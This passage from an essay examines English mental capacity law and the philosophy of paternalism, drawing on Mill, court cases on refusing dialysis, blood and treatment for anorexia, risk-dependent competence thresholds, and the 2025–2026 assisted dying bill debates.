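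Gerald Dworkin argues in *Paternalism* that utilitarian reasoning, which judges a rule by its results, can establish only a presumption against interfering, not an absolute ban. Research on cognitive bias also challenges Mill's premise that people usually judge their own interests well.

### The value of choosing, and learning from it

Dworkin finds another argument in Mill, based on the value of free choice itself. In JB's case, Mr Justice Jackson similarly called the freedom to choose for oneself "a part of what it means to be a human being". On this view, a life someone runs for himself is better in one respect than the same life arranged for him by others, even if he runs it badly. Many people would refuse to hand all their decisions to a wise manager, even one who was sure to do better.

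Mr Reid's refusal has this kind of value. But if all that matters is how much choice he has, it would be better to force him to take tablets for a week, since this would take one choice from him and give him perhaps thirty more years of choosing. To defend his refusal, we must also claim that others have to respect the choices he actually makes, even when overriding one would give him many more. Dworkin thinks even the argument from the value of choice permits some paternalism.

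*On Liberty* also argues that people learn by choosing. Mill held that people exercise their judgement "only in making a choice", and that it grows stronger with use, as muscles do. A young man with a learning disability who has just moved into his first flat may waste a month's money and manage better the next month because of it. If a support worker keeps the cash for him, he loses that chance to learn.

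This argument works only if the chooser survives his mistake and faces similar decisions later, and Mr Reid will not. Other people might learn from his death. Mill thought that people who harm themselves usually set a useful example, because everyone can see the consequences. But that would be a reason to let Mr Reid die for other people's benefit, which hardly respects him.

### Insult and equal standing

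People can resent being overruled even when the other person turns out to be right. Some philosophers explain this by how the paternalist treats the person he is trying to help. Cholbi quotes Seana Shiffrin's description of paternalism as an "intrusion into and insult to" a person's agency. Drawing on Jonathan Quong, he says the paternalist treats the other person as inferior to him in making this decision, and acts on that judgement by interfering with the person's will. Cholbi thinks the intrusion is the basic wrong and the insult follows from it.

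The argument, applied to Mr Reid, has three premises. Adults with at least a minimum level of ability have equal standing to run their own lives. A doctor who overrules Mr Reid for his own good acts on the belief that his judgement is worse than hers. Acting on that belief wrongs him even if the belief is true.

The last of these is the hardest to accept. Mr Reid's judgement about the tablets does seem worse than his doctor's, and it isn't obvious how a true belief can be an insult. Cholbi replies that the ability to make rational choices is by nature fallible, so respecting it only when it works perfectly is not respecting it. He also draws on Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect", which holds that once someone has the minimum abilities, how well they reason should not influence how others treat them. Others may notice that the person reasons badly but should set it aside, as a judge sets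 aside inadmissible evidence. Similarly, in capacity law, an assessor who finds that a person has capacity has no further say over what that person decides.

On this argument, Mr Reid has the same standing as a patient who makes a sensible choice, but that may not be enough to protect his right to refuse. Cholbi treats paternalism as a strong objection that a large enough benefit could outweigh, and decades of life from a week of tablets is an enormous benefit. He also thinks that hiding an option from someone so that he never considers it is worse than distorting how he weighs it, which is worse than stopping him from carrying out his choice. So lying to frighten Mr Reid into taking the tablets would be more paternalistic than forcing them on him, although force also involves violence, which might make it worse overall. Under English law, none of this weighing applies once a patient with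 capacity has validly refused.

### Misuse of the power to overrule

Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct was that, when the public does interfere, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". He thought people with this power mostly enforce their own preferences, and gave laws against alcohol and Sunday amusements as examples. The argument assumes that nobody can confine the power to the cases that justify it, and that its misuse would do more harm than its proper use would do good.

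Overruling Mr Reid would probably do good in his own case, but he is protected because it is hard to write an exception for him that would not also apply to other people. One possible exception would let doctors override a refusal whenever the treatment was trivial, the patient would otherwise die and his reasons were poor. A surgeon applying it might think a blood transfusion trivial and override the refusal of a committed Jehovah's Witness, who considers it a sin.

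Parliament could instead let a court decide after hearing evidence, and the court might get most cases right. If it saved nine people like Mr Reid for every Jehovah's Witness it wrongly overruled, an absolute right would be hard to defend on the danger of misuse alone. Someone who also accepted the argument from standing could reply that the court had wronged even those nine, but would still have to explain why that wrong mattered more than their lives.

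Mill's argument from knowledge depends on whether the person knows their own interests better than others do, and the argument from misuse depends on how well others would use their power over that person. Both arguments could weaken if the person's adviser were far more capable than any human. The argument from learning depends on whether the person is likely to get better at choosing, regardless of who knows better now. The arguments from the value of choosing and from equal standing do not depend on who knows better, but each needs a further premise to show that the right must be absolute.

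### What the right does not cover

The right to make unwise decisions does not permit anyone to harm other people. Mill held that society may advise, persuade or avoid a person whose conduct affects only himself, but may punish conduct that harms others. He knew that a man who ruins himself usually hurts his family too, and argued that others may step in when the man breaks a specific duty or creates a definite risk of damage to somebody else. For example, a police officer should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. Similarly, even if Mrs Hall has capacity to decide to go home, she has no right to endanger her neighbours with the gas cooker.

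In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson left open whether a woman could refuse treatment if her refusal might kill a viable foetus. The Court of Appeal held in *St George's Healthcare NHS Trust v S* (1998) that she could. But the Mental Health Act 1983 makes a large exception for psychiatric treatment. Doctors can in some circumstances treat a detained patient's mental disorder without her consent, even if she has capacity to refuse. JB, who was free to refuse an amputation, took antipsychotic drugs to avoid being sent back to hospital.

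A right to refuse treatment does not give patients a right to whatever treatment they want. Lord Donaldson described the patient's choice as one between "the treatments being offered". JB could refuse an amputation below the knee, but she could not make a surgeon perform a different operation that he thought was wrong for her. Mrs Hall can likewise refuse the care home, but that does not oblige the council to pay for a nurse to sit with her every night.

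## Errors of reasoning and differences of value

Mrs Hall might want to go home for either of two reasons. She may believe that she never fell and that her daughter made up the story about the cooker. Or she may know that she will probably fall again, and would rather have one year among her own things than five in a care home. In the first case she is choosing badly by her own values, because she doesn't want to lie on the kitchen floor all night and doesn't see that going home makes this likely. In the second she may be choosing well by values that her daughter rejects, and learning more about falls would not show her that she had made a mistake.

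People can make mistakes by their own standards in several ways. They may believe something false. They may accept a general fact but fail to apply it to themselves, as Mrs Hall would if she agreed that frail people fall on steep stairs but did not see herself as frail. Or they may reach a conclusion and be unable to act on it. The functional test is meant to identify only some of these errors, since healthy people also make them every day, and it is not meant to identify differences of value. A mistake amounts to incapacity only if an impairment makes the person unable to overcome it.

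A rough way to tell an error of reasoning from a difference of value is to ask what the person would do if someone corrected her mistake. If Mrs Hall accepted that she had fallen and still wanted to go home, her choice did not depend on the false belief.

### The woman who refused dialysis

Mr Justice MacDonald (2015), in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, had to distinguish an error of reasoning from a difference of value. C, who was about 50, had taken an overdose of paracetamol in September 2015 that damaged her liver and kidneys. The hospital kept her alive with dialysis, usually for four hours three times a week. In November she refused to continue, although without dialysis she would probably die within five to ten days.

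C's liver consultant put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95%, but the chance was falling. Most patients with this injury recover within four to six weeks, and C was nearly nine weeks past the overdose. The consultant thought that if she had not recovered after three months, the chance would be below 20% and she would need long-term dialysis or a transplant. The hospital asked the Court of Protection to let it treat her by force, which would have meant sedating her almost to unconsciousness for each dialysis session.

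Newspapers gave C's private life a lot of attention. 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015) deliberately omits most of it, but some of it mattered to the result. C's daughter, V, told the court that C had always based her choices on looks, money and what she called her "sparkly" lifestyle. C had said for years that she would not let herself grow old. After a diagnosis of breast cancer in December 2014, she refused a drug because it made her fat, and nobody seems to have questioned her capacity then. The following summer she lost a long relationship, her business and her home.

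The hospital accepted that C could understand the relevant information, retain it and communicate her decision. That left "use or weigh", on which three psychiatrists disagreed:

- Dr R, who worked at the hospital, thought that C had closed her mind to the possibility of recovery. He put this down, tentatively, to a personality disorder.
- Professor P, who gave a second opinion, agreed that she could not weigh her prognosis. He added that she could not imagine alternative futures or put herself in her daughters' shoes.
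- Dr Stevens, whom the hospital and the family instructed jointly, concluded that she had capacity, although he too diagnosed a personality disorder. His report gave no reasons. It quoted C accepting that she might recover, but did not mention that she had taken a strong opioid painkiller about two hours earlier.

MacDonald started from the rule that to "weigh" a piece of information, a person must be able to use it and decide how much it matters compared with the rest. If she can do that, she may give it any weight, including none. So if two patients ignore the same prognosis, one because she cannot take it into account and the other because she has considered it and doesn't care, only the first would lack capacity.

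He then looked for evidence of which kind of patient C was. She had told Dr Stevens "I know that I could get better", but said that she did not want it. She had told her daughters repeatedly that she wanted to die whether or not her kidneys improved. In September, her father and a friend had helped persuade her to change her mind and accept dialysis, which suggested that she could respond to reasons. The medical notes also showed that her doctors had been less consistently hopeful than the two psychiatrists assumed. The day before one refusal, a doctor had told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be. Her fear of lifelong dialysis was therefore not irrational. She also had other reasons for refusing, including pain, exhaustion and the loss of the life she had enjoyed.

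C indicated that correcting her mistake would not change her decision. A representative of the Official Solicitor asked whether she would make the same decision if she knew she was going to get better, and she said yes.

MacDonald held that the hospital had not proved that C lacked capacity. He was concerned that Dr R had set the test too high by looking for a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position", which few people reach before making a decision. If C had failed the functional test, he would also have found it hard to say that her disorder was the cause, because a stubborn person with self-centred views could behave the same way. His ruling left the doctors free to keep trying to persuade her. C died some days after the hearing, before MacDonald had published his reasons.

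He called the case finely balanced, and the evidence can be read the other way. On the day she spoke to Dr Stevens, C told Dr R that she had only "a tiny sliver of hope" of getting better. She was ill and in pain, and had attempted suicide two months earlier, so her refusal might have come from despair that would have passed. The best evidence against this was her daughters' account of how she had lived and talked for decades. V argued that her mother could weigh the prospect of a tolerable life but had a different idea of what was tolerable.

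MacDonald read the Act as requiring the hospital to prove that C could neither use nor weigh the information. 39 Essex Chambers thought that failing at either was enough, but did not think this would have changed the result. The difference could matter for a patient who compares the options sensibly but cannot act on the comparison, as some people with anorexia describe.

### Refusing blood

Some values leave a person with little or nothing to weigh. RC, a 23-year-old prisoner detained under the Mental Health Act, had a serious personality disorder and injured himself so badly that he might need a blood transfusion. A psychiatrist quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS Trust v RC* (2014) observed that there was "relatively little 'weighing'" in RC's refusal because he was a Jehovah's Witness and his faith absolutely banned blood products. Taken literally, this would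 mean that no devout Witness has capacity to refuse blood.

Mr Justice Mostyn declined to apply the test that way. He took an example from Mill, who wrote that Muslims regard eating pork with instinctive disgust. Mostyn said that no Muslim could "weigh" the merits of pork, and that Parliament cannot have intended a central rule of an accepted religion to put a believer's capacity in doubt. He declared that RC had full capacity to refuse.

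In a 2004 case, a woman refused a transfusion because she thought it would give her more evil blood. According to *NHS Trust v T*, a note on the case, she feared that this would make her more likely to commit evil acts. If that were true, her refusal would be responsible. Like RC, she reasoned consistently from a premise that her doctors rejected, but the courts protected only his decision.

RC could agree with his doctors about everything medical, including the chance that he would die, and still refuse a transfusion. The woman's refusal depended on a claim about what happens to blood after a transfusion, which doctors have good reason to think false. This is a better way to distinguish them than Mostyn's reference to an "accepted religion", which suggests that it matters how many people share a belief and would leave a religious eccentric with less protection than a member of a large church.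 The distinction isn't completely clear, since no laboratory test could show whether blood is evil. Part of the difference is that her belief was a delusion, and that RC's refusal came almost entirely from a faith he had adopted while he had capacity.

Belonging to a religion is not enough to make a refusal of treatment an expression of faith. Wheeler (2019), in *Reasons for refusing blood*, describes D, a woman with autism and a mild learning disability who had broken her leg. Her surgeon thought she had a 50% chance of needing blood during the operation. She called herself a Jehovah's Witness and could recite scripture, but she couldn't explain why the religion prohibits transfusion or see that having the operation might mean needing one. She said she wanted the surgery, wanted to go home and did not want to die. The court found that she lacked capacity and that a transfusion would not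 override beliefs central to who she was. Refusing blood could have prevented D from getting what she said she wanted, whereas RC's aim was to refuse blood.

### Anorexia and "pathological values"

Anorexia nervosa makes the distinction even harder to draw, because the illness may change what a person cares about as well as what she believes. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* reviews three Court of Protection cases in which the court found that the patient lacked capacity. One patient, Ms X, could understand her condition and repeat what doctors had told her. Mr Justice Peter Jackson held that another, E, could not meaningfully weigh the advantages of eating, because her compulsion to keep calories out had become "the card that trumps all others".

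But RC's faith also outweighed everything else, and C gave no weight to an excellent prognosis. If an overriding concern is acceptable in their cases, the objection to E's must be something other than its strength. Jackson's word "compulsion" suggests one possible objection. A compulsion may force someone to act against her own wishes, and it would then be an error by her own standards.

Anorexia does not always remove capacity. Elzakkers and colleagues studied 70 women with anorexia, who had been ill for 8.6 years on average. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. The MacCAT-T, a structured interview that tests for abilities like those on Appelbaum and Grisso's list, gave a similar split of 43 and 25. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites these figures against the claim that all patients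 with anorexia lack the capacity to refuse treatment. Critics reply that standard tests miss the kind of impairment that anorexia causes.

That criticism owes much to the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues, who interviewed ten patients with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and some of their parents in the early 2000s. The patients did well on the MacCAT-T, but in open-ended interviews they described difficulties in their thinking and changes in their values. Some placed thinness above nearly everything else, including the risk of death, and some regarded anorexia as part of who they were. The study was too small to establish how common this is, but it showed that a patient can do well on the standard questions while holding values that her illness may have produced.

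Tan and colleagues called these "pathological values". *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* explains that the term covers values that originate in the disorder and not in the person. The argument is roughly that a decision deserves respect because it expresses the person's own values. Doctors diagnose anorexia partly by an intense fear of fatness, and the high value patients place on thinness tends to fade when the illness does. On this view, the value therefore belongs to the illness, and a refusal based on it is not fully the patient's own.

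Many psychiatrists share this view. In the survey *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% agreed that refusing treatment results from the influence of anorexia and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, a study of doctors in Japan, the UK and the USA, suggests adding "psychopathological values" to what assessors consider. Doctors could then judge that a patient who refuses life-saving care has impaired capacity, and would no longer have to choose between saving her life and respecting her self-determination.

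This is a reason to distrust the proposal. Assessors would remove the dilemma by changing the test until it gave the answer they wanted, as under the outcome approach that the Law Commission rejected. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports a related complaint that assessments in anorexia are circular, because the assessor presumes incapacity from the diagnosis and pays little attention to the patient's reasons.

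Showing that an illness caused a value is also not enough to discredit it, because illness changes many people's values in ways that nobody calls pathological. A man who recovers from a heart attack may stop caring about his career, and his employer cannot disregard his resignation on the ground that the heart attack caused it. Supporters of Tan's view can answer that anorexia is a mental disorder and that the values it produces usually fade with recovery. But some patients have had anorexia since their early teens, so they have no earlier adult values for doctors to restore, and the illness may have become part of their lasting identity.

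Some writers try to explain the incapacity without condemning the value. *First, do no harm* argues that patients often list the risks of refusing treatment fluently but fail to see that the risks apply to them, and adds that malnutrition affects the brain. If so, the problem is an error that the existing test can catch, provided the assessor checks more than whether the patient can repeat the facts. *The ability to value*, a 2024 paper, objects that clinicians should not decide which values are correct, and proposes assessing whether a patient is *able* to value. It points out that many patients strongly want to be thin and also do not want to die. Most hard decisions involve a conflict of this kind, but a patient who cannot take her wish to live into account when deciding whether to eat is failing by her own standard.

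That covers patients who are torn, but not a patient who understands that she is starving, applies this to herself, and calmly prefers death to gaining weight. She could be found to lack capacity only on the ground that her preference is bad or that her illness produced it, and the functional test includes neither ground.

### Insight into one's own condition

Doctors often say that a patient "lacks insight", meaning that she does not recognise her illness or its effects. In *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025), usually known as *CT v Lambeth*, Mrs Justice Theis considered whether a person needs insight to have capacity. CT was a man in his fifties who had suffered a head injury at 12, misused drugs and alcohol, and spent long periods sleeping on the streets. He was fit to leave hospital, but professionals disagreed about whether he could decide where to live and what care to accept. Doctors mostly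 thought he could not, and social workers mostly thought he could. At one joint assessment, two doctors and a social work manager reached opposite conclusions.

The first judge listed the information that CT had to understand, including that CT had several mental impairments and that these affected his decisions about care and residence. The judge found that CT lacked capacity because he could not weigh the information about his impairments.

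Theis allowed the appeal because the reasoning was circular. If the relevant information includes the claim that CT's impairments distort his judgement, he fails the functional test by disagreeing with it. The assessor must then ask whether an impairment caused the failure, and the disagreement seems to show that it did. As the Official Solicitor's barrister put it, CT "cannot weigh the impact of his mental impairment because of his mental impairment". He could pass only by accepting that his judgement was unreliable. Mind, which also intervened in this case, warned that "the person's agreement risks becoming a de facto requirement for capacity".

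CT was also treated unfairly in practice. According to his barrister, nobody had told him that his impairments counted as relevant information or helped him to understand it. Yet he understood some of what mattered. By the time of the hearing he had given up the idea of returning to the streets, and had told one assessor "I can't do anything without help."

Theis sent the case back to the first judge without deciding whether CT had capacity. No one opposed the appeal, so she heard no argument for the other side. But her reasoning follows closely from the order of questions that the Supreme Court set out in *JB*, and from the Act's wording, which does not mention insight. She accepted that a lack of insight may be relevant evidence, for example of whether someone has an impairment. Assessors who rely on it must record what they mean by the term and how it affects the person's ability to understand,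 retain, use or weigh the information.

For Mrs Hall, this means that she does not have to agree that she has dementia, but she does have to understand that she has left the gas on twice and might do it again. She could explain these lapses by saying that she is old and tired, and still understand everything she needs for the decision.

Disagreement about physical illness is harder, because the patient may need the diagnosis to know the consequences of refusing treatment. Theis quotes a 2024 Court of Appeal decision, *Hemachandran v Thirumalesh*, which was more cautious than Mr Justice Munby had been in 2007. The trial judge had been wrong to treat a patient's disbelief as decisive. But where there is an objectively verifiable medical consensus about what will happen with or without treatment, someone who rejects it may be unable to understand or weigh the information. Disbelief is therefore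 a reason to investigate further, and an assessor might find that the patient has a delusion or that her previous doctors were wrong.

### Can an assessor avoid judging values?

Parliament tried to keep judgements about values out of capacity assessments. *From Best Interests to Better Interests* (Coggon and Kong, 2021) traces the debates on the bill that became the Act. Lord Brennan proposed that a decision should have no effect if the doctor or a court thought it "wholly irrational", or if it went against a public interest such as preserving life. Parliament did not adopt his amendment. Ministers defended unwise decisions as a normal part of running one's own life.

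Coggon and Kong argue that the Act nevertheless places conflicting demands on judges. It requires them to respect unwise decisions, but judges have often understood best interests as the opposite of an unwise choice. In *Re P* (2009), a case about a man's will, Mr Justice Lewison wrote that "a consciously unwise decision will rarely if ever be made in P's best interests". Judges are therefore not supposed to treat a foolish choice as evidence that a person lacks capacity, but if they find that the person does lack it, the foolishness becomes a reason against following the person's wishes. Coggon and Kong think that judges cannot keep the two stages separate in practice, and that ideas about wisdom also affect assessments of capacity, especially when a court considers how someone weighs information.

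They trace these ideas to Aristotle, for whom practical wisdom meant deliberating well about the good life as a whole. A wise person has ends worth pursuing and chooses good means to them. If good deliberation requires both, nobody can judge how well C weighed her prognosis without some view about whether sparkle is worth more than survival.

To say that someone failed to weigh a fact, an assessor has to think that the fact should have counted for something. Professor P complained that C could not put herself in her daughters' shoes. But whether a mother should consider her daughters' grief before refusing treatment is a moral question, and a selfish person may reason very well. In the case of L, another patient with anorexia, the judge mentioned her "inappropriate indifference to matters of life and death", which requires a judgment about how much indifference is appropriate.

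The reply is that the assessor can judge the decision by the person's own settled values. MacDonald needed to know what C's views about ageing were and whether her refusal made sense in light of them, but he did not need to share them. On this approach, an assessor criticises a decision only where it conflicts with what the person cares about, as D's refusal of blood would have conflicted with her wish to go home. The assessor still has to interpret those values, but that is a question of evidence, which relatives and old letters can help to answer.

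This reply works well for C, who had articulate daughters and had behaved consistently for decades. It helps less with people whose values conflict or have recently changed. Coggon and Kong discuss Dr A, a man who went on hunger strike to avoid deportation. At different times he wanted to die, did not want to die but accepted that he might, and was glad that others had kept him alive. They suggest that because his statements conflicted, the court defaulted to the outcome that seemed wise, which was to save his life. A young woman whose anorexia began at 13 presents the opposite difficulty, because her most settled value may be thinness.

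C's long-held values were good evidence that she was weighing the information rather than failing to listen. The lack of such a history is much weaker evidence of incapacity, since people convert, fall in love and change their minds even at 84, so an assessor should be careful about what she infers from it. Mr Reid has never said anything that explains why he won't take tablets. An assessor who found that he lacked capacity for that reason would be making him justify his refusal, which *Re T* does not require of a patient with capacity.

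## Whether riskier decisions should need more ability

The functional test ends in a yes or a no, but the abilities it examines come in degrees. Mrs Hall may follow everything the ward doctor tells her about falls but not understand his explanation of the care home's fees. Philosophers use "competence" both for these abilities and for the status of having enough of them to decide with authority. Den Hartogh (2015) argues in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that many discussions go wrong from the start because they do not distinguish the two meanings.

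How much Mrs Hall understands is a question of fact, which a careful assessor could in principle answer, but whether she understands enough is a moral question. Similarly, a driving examiner can count a learner's mistakes exactly, but how many should fail her depends on how bad it is to let a dangerous driver onto the road compared with keeping a safe one off it. A low standard for competence leaves more people to make disastrous choices that they barely understand, while a high one takes more decisions away from people who could have made them. Den Hartogh observes that few people would be competent to decide anything if the law demanded perfect understanding.

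### A line that moves with the risk

According to den Hartogh, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1990) that a person needs more ability to count as competent when the possible harm from her decision is more severe or more likely.

Suppose Mrs Hall catches pneumonia on the ward. Antibiotics will probably cure it with mild side effects, but without them she is likely to die. She is feverish, and although she knows she is ill and that the antibiotics should help, she keeps losing track of how dangerous it would be to refuse them. Suppose also that her ability to decide could be scored, and that she scores 60 out of 100. A risk-dependent standard might require only 40 to accept the antibiotics, because little can go wrong, but 80 to refuse them. She would then have capacity to accept the treatment but not to refuse it, even though her mental state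 is the same in both cases.

The argument for this standard is that any fixed line will be too low for some decisions or too high for others. With the line at 40 for every decision, Mrs Hall could die because of a refusal she only half understands. With the line at 80, staff would have to take over small decisions from people who manage them well. A line that rises with the risk is strict only where strictness might prevent serious harm.

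A risky decision can be simple. A complicated decision needs more ability on any functional test, because there is more to understand, but Mr Reid's decision about his tablets is very simple, even though refusing them would kill him. Under a fixed standard, he passes if he understands that he will die without them and can use that fact in deciding. A risk-dependent standard requires more, but it isn't obvious what else he could show besides a better reason for refusing, which *Re T* does not require.

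### Able to accept but not to refuse

The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that nobody can be competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it. Mrs Hall has one choice to make about the antibiotics, and whether she is able to make it shouldn't depend on whether she accepts or refuses them.

Den Hartogh thinks that Wicclair is right about competence as a status, though not about competence as a matter of degree. A patient's choice can be evidence of how able she is to decide, just as a pupil's answer to a sum is evidence of whether she can do it. But someone with the status of competence has authority over the decision, and others must accept her answer whatever it is. If Mrs Hall has no authority to refuse the antibiotics, she has none to accept them either. If she later changed her mind, her agreement would not be valid consent, and the doctors would need some other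 authority to treat her. Hospitals seldom notice this because nobody checks the competence of a patient who agrees.

This does not rule out every risk-dependent standard. Den Hartogh answers Wicclair by attaching the risk to the whole choice rather than to the option the patient picks. Mrs Hall has to choose between antibiotics and no antibiotics, and one of these options will probably kill her, so the choice is a high-risk task even if she favours the safe option. She needs an ability of 80 and has 60, so she cannot make this choice with authority, whichever option she prefers. She might still have the authority to choose between two equally good antibiotics. Authority often has limits of this kind. In an example den Hartogh takes from John Locke, a sergeant may order a soldier to advance under fire but not to empty his pockets.

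The answer is consistent, but it has a drawback that Buchanan and Brock's version avoids. Many patients who agree to life-saving treatment are feverish, frightened or in pain. If the danger of refusing also raises the level of ability needed to accept, a hospital that applied the standard faithfully would have to find many of these patients incompetent. Most would still get the same treatment, but someone else would make the decision.

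### Whether the moving line hides paternalism

Mill imagined a man about to step onto a bridge that is close to collapse. A passer-by may stop him to make sure he knows the danger, since the man presumably doesn't want to fall into the canyon. Philosophers call interference like this soft paternalism, because the man's choice was not a competent one. Hard paternalism means stopping someone for his own good when his choice is competent. Mill and the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought hard paternalism is never justified, and Feinberg thought the soft kind is hardly paternalism at all.

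Den Hartogh accepts this in the bridge case, where the man will be grateful once he hears the reason. But if a woman's carers will not let her cook or spend her own money because she has dementia, explaining why will not make her accept it. She will feel, as a competent person would, that they are not treating her as an equal.

His main complaint is that a risk-dependent standard conceals hard paternalism. Suppose two doctors both want to give Mr Reid his tablets by force. One thinks he is competent but that the danger is great enough to justify overruling him, while the other thinks the danger makes him incompetent. They have weighed the same things and reached the same result, but only the first admits to overruling a man who can decide for himself. The second can truthfully claim never to override a competent patient, because he counted every reason for overriding Mr Reid as a reason to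 find him incompetent.

Den Hartogh would therefore stop treating competence as a yes-or-no status. Doctors and judges would ask directly whether to respect a decision, openly weighing the person's abilities, the likely harm, how much the decision matters to the way they live, and how invasive it would be to stop them. Making someone wear a moped helmet, for example, is far less invasive than locking them up or medicating them by force.

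He challenges people who prefer a fixed threshold to justify where they set it. If only self-government matters, anyone who can tell two options apart and pick one should qualify, including many people whom existing tests exclude. A stricter threshold, he argues, must rest partly on concern for people's welfare. Some decisions put much more welfare at stake than others, so that concern is a reason to vary the threshold between decisions.

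One possible reply is that autonomy involves shaping a life around lasting values, not just picking an option. That takes real ability, so the required level of ability can be fairly high without any appeal to welfare. Den Hartogh answers that some decisions also affect the shape of a life much more than others do, so on this view the required level would still vary from decision to decision. He admits that he has not ruled out every possible explanation of a fixed level.

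He also concedes that people are bad at judging what is in someone else's interests, and calls this the strongest argument for a fixed line, at least in law. That is a large concession because it brings back Mill's worry about misuse. Doctors who could openly weigh Mr Reid's refusal could also weigh C's, and might underestimate how much her refusal meant to her. If they gave their reasons openly, a court could correct them more easily, but only if the case reached it in time.

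### Risk by the patient's own values

Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, keeps a competence threshold that rises with risk because he wants to secure a complete right to non-interference for people who meet it. Under this right, others may not block or delay their plans, or keep checking whether they are competent. He includes delay because people care about when they finish a project as well as whether they finish it.

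Roberts tests for three abilities: acquiring knowledge, choosing means that suit one's ends, and forming and revising a plan of life. A riskier decision requires more of these abilities, but he measures risk by the person's own values. He compares two people who ask surgeons to remove a healthy limb. Sandra has wanted to lose a leg for years, has practised living on crutches and in a wheelchair, and accepts the inconvenience. The amputation is not very risky by her values, so her threshold is low and she meets it. A barista who still dreams of becoming a full-time magician wants a surgeon to remove his hand. He does card tricks and hates accepting help, so the operation threatens much of what he cares about. His threshold is high and he does not meet it, although he could have met Sandra's.

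This protects unusual people much better than a standard based on medical risk. RC, the prisoner who refused blood because of his faith, would need to show less ability than a patient without that faith, since for him the transfusion is the greater harm. It gives less protection to people who are changing their minds. The magician may have decided last month that he no longer cares about card tricks, and an assessor who measures the risk by his old ambitions will make it harder for him to act on his new ones. Roberts accepts that demanding more ability of the magician comes close to "requiring" him to live by his own values, but considers this compatible with respecting his autonomy, though the magician may disagree if he wants to abandon those values.

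Wicclair's objection also applies to Roberts, who makes it easier to show competence for a safe option than for a dangerous one. Roberts could use den Hartogh's answer and attach the risk to the whole choice, but then the magician would be incompetent to decide to keep his hand.

### What English law requires

In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson seemed to adopt a risk-dependent standard. He thought that more serious decisions required greater capacity, and told doctors faced with a refusal to ask whether the patient's capacity was "commensurate with the gravity of the decision". The case summary *Re T (An Adult) (Consent to Medical Treatment)* shows that he had in mind patients whose capacity is temporarily reduced, as Miss T's might have been by her painkillers.

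Parliament did not put his remark into the Mental Capacity Act. The Act requires the same four abilities for every decision and sets no higher level for dangerous ones. The test may still be harder to pass for a serious decision, because there are often more foreseeable consequences to understand. Doctors also check more carefully when more is at stake. They may consult a psychiatrist about a patient who wants to refuse heart surgery, but not about one with a broken finger. Checking carefully makes them surer of the answer but does not raise the level of ability the patient needs.

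Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, confused these points in January 2025 when he gave evidence to MPs examining a bill to legalise assisted dying. Hansard's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Second sitting)* (2025), the official parliamentary record, records him describing an "absolute expectation" within the Act that people need more capacity for more serious decisions. Alex Ruck Keene pointed out that this was "not accurate". Whitty then wrote to the MPs that he could have put it "more clearly", according to *Whitty admits getting it wrong on capacity to choose assisted suicide* by the Christian Institute, a campaign group. In Today's Wills and Probate's *Chris Whitty admits error in assisted dying evidence to MPs*, the Conservative MP Danny Kruger complained that the correction came too late, because MPs had already relied on the evidence when they voted down amendments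 to tighten the test.

Whitty's description may fit practice better than it fits the law. He told the MPs that the expectation was also built into "the way that things are done". Den Hartogh likewise believes that people normally let risk affect their judgements of competence.

### Capacity to end one's own life

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have allowed adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live to get help to end their lives, if two doctors and an expert panel approved. The Bill used the Mental Capacity Act's test. Whitty supported using this test because doctors use the Act daily and senior judges have clarified it. He thought six or seven doctors asked about the same patient would almost always agree.

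Gareth Owen, a professor of psychological medicine at King's College London, gave evidence that capacity assessments under the Act are quite reliable in current practice, but that nobody can expect the same reliability for a decision to die, which is so profound and so new (Parallel Parliament, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Fourteenth sitting) Debate*, 2025). A few months earlier, in *Capacity to end one's own life?*, Owen (2024) had described researchers as only "at the foothills" of knowing how to define and assess this capacity.

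Part of the difficulty is that an assessor needs to know what the patient must understand. Mr Reid has to understand an infection and a course of tablets. CLADD (2025), a King's College London research group on life-and-death decisions to which Owen belongs, argues that a person deciding to end her life is comparing living with not living. She and her doctor can exchange facts about living, but hardly any uncontroversial ones about not living. The group calls the relevant information "essentially existential". If that is right, a stricter test would not help much until somebody had worked out what it should test.

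Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman (2025), in *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, raised a separate worry about the presumption of capacity. If the panel was still in doubt after every inquiry, the presumption would oblige it to find that the patient had capacity to end her life. The Act's other protections would also have had strange effects. Staff would have had a duty to help a patient become able to make the decision, and someone who could not weigh the information but had no identifiable impairment would have been found to have capacity.

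One proposal was to drop the presumption, so that the panel had to be satisfied that the patient had capacity. The MP Daniel Francis had earlier moved an amendment with the same aim (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Public Bill Committees debates in the Commons on 26th Feb*, 2025). Dropping the presumption differs from a risk-dependent standard because the patient would need the same abilities as before, but the decision would go against them if the evidence was evenly balanced.

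There is a good reason to accept this for assisted dying but reject it for refusals of treatment. If Mr Reid had to prove his capacity and narrowly failed, doctors could force treatment on him. If a dying patient narrowly failed under the Bill, nobody would do anything to her against her will, because, as Owen and colleagues note, no one could ever make a best-interests decision to end her life. She would go without the help she asked for, which could still be a terrible loss if she did have capacity, so the change would protect some people but harm others.

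Parliament never settled the matter. The Commons passed the assisted dying Bill in June 2025, but peers tabled more than 1,200 amendments, over 800 of them from seven members (Clarke, *Assisted dying will not become law after time runs out*, 2026). The Bill ran out of time in April 2026 without a final vote in the Lords. The MP Lauren Edwards then brought an almost identical bill to the Commons, which rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026 (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England*, 2026).

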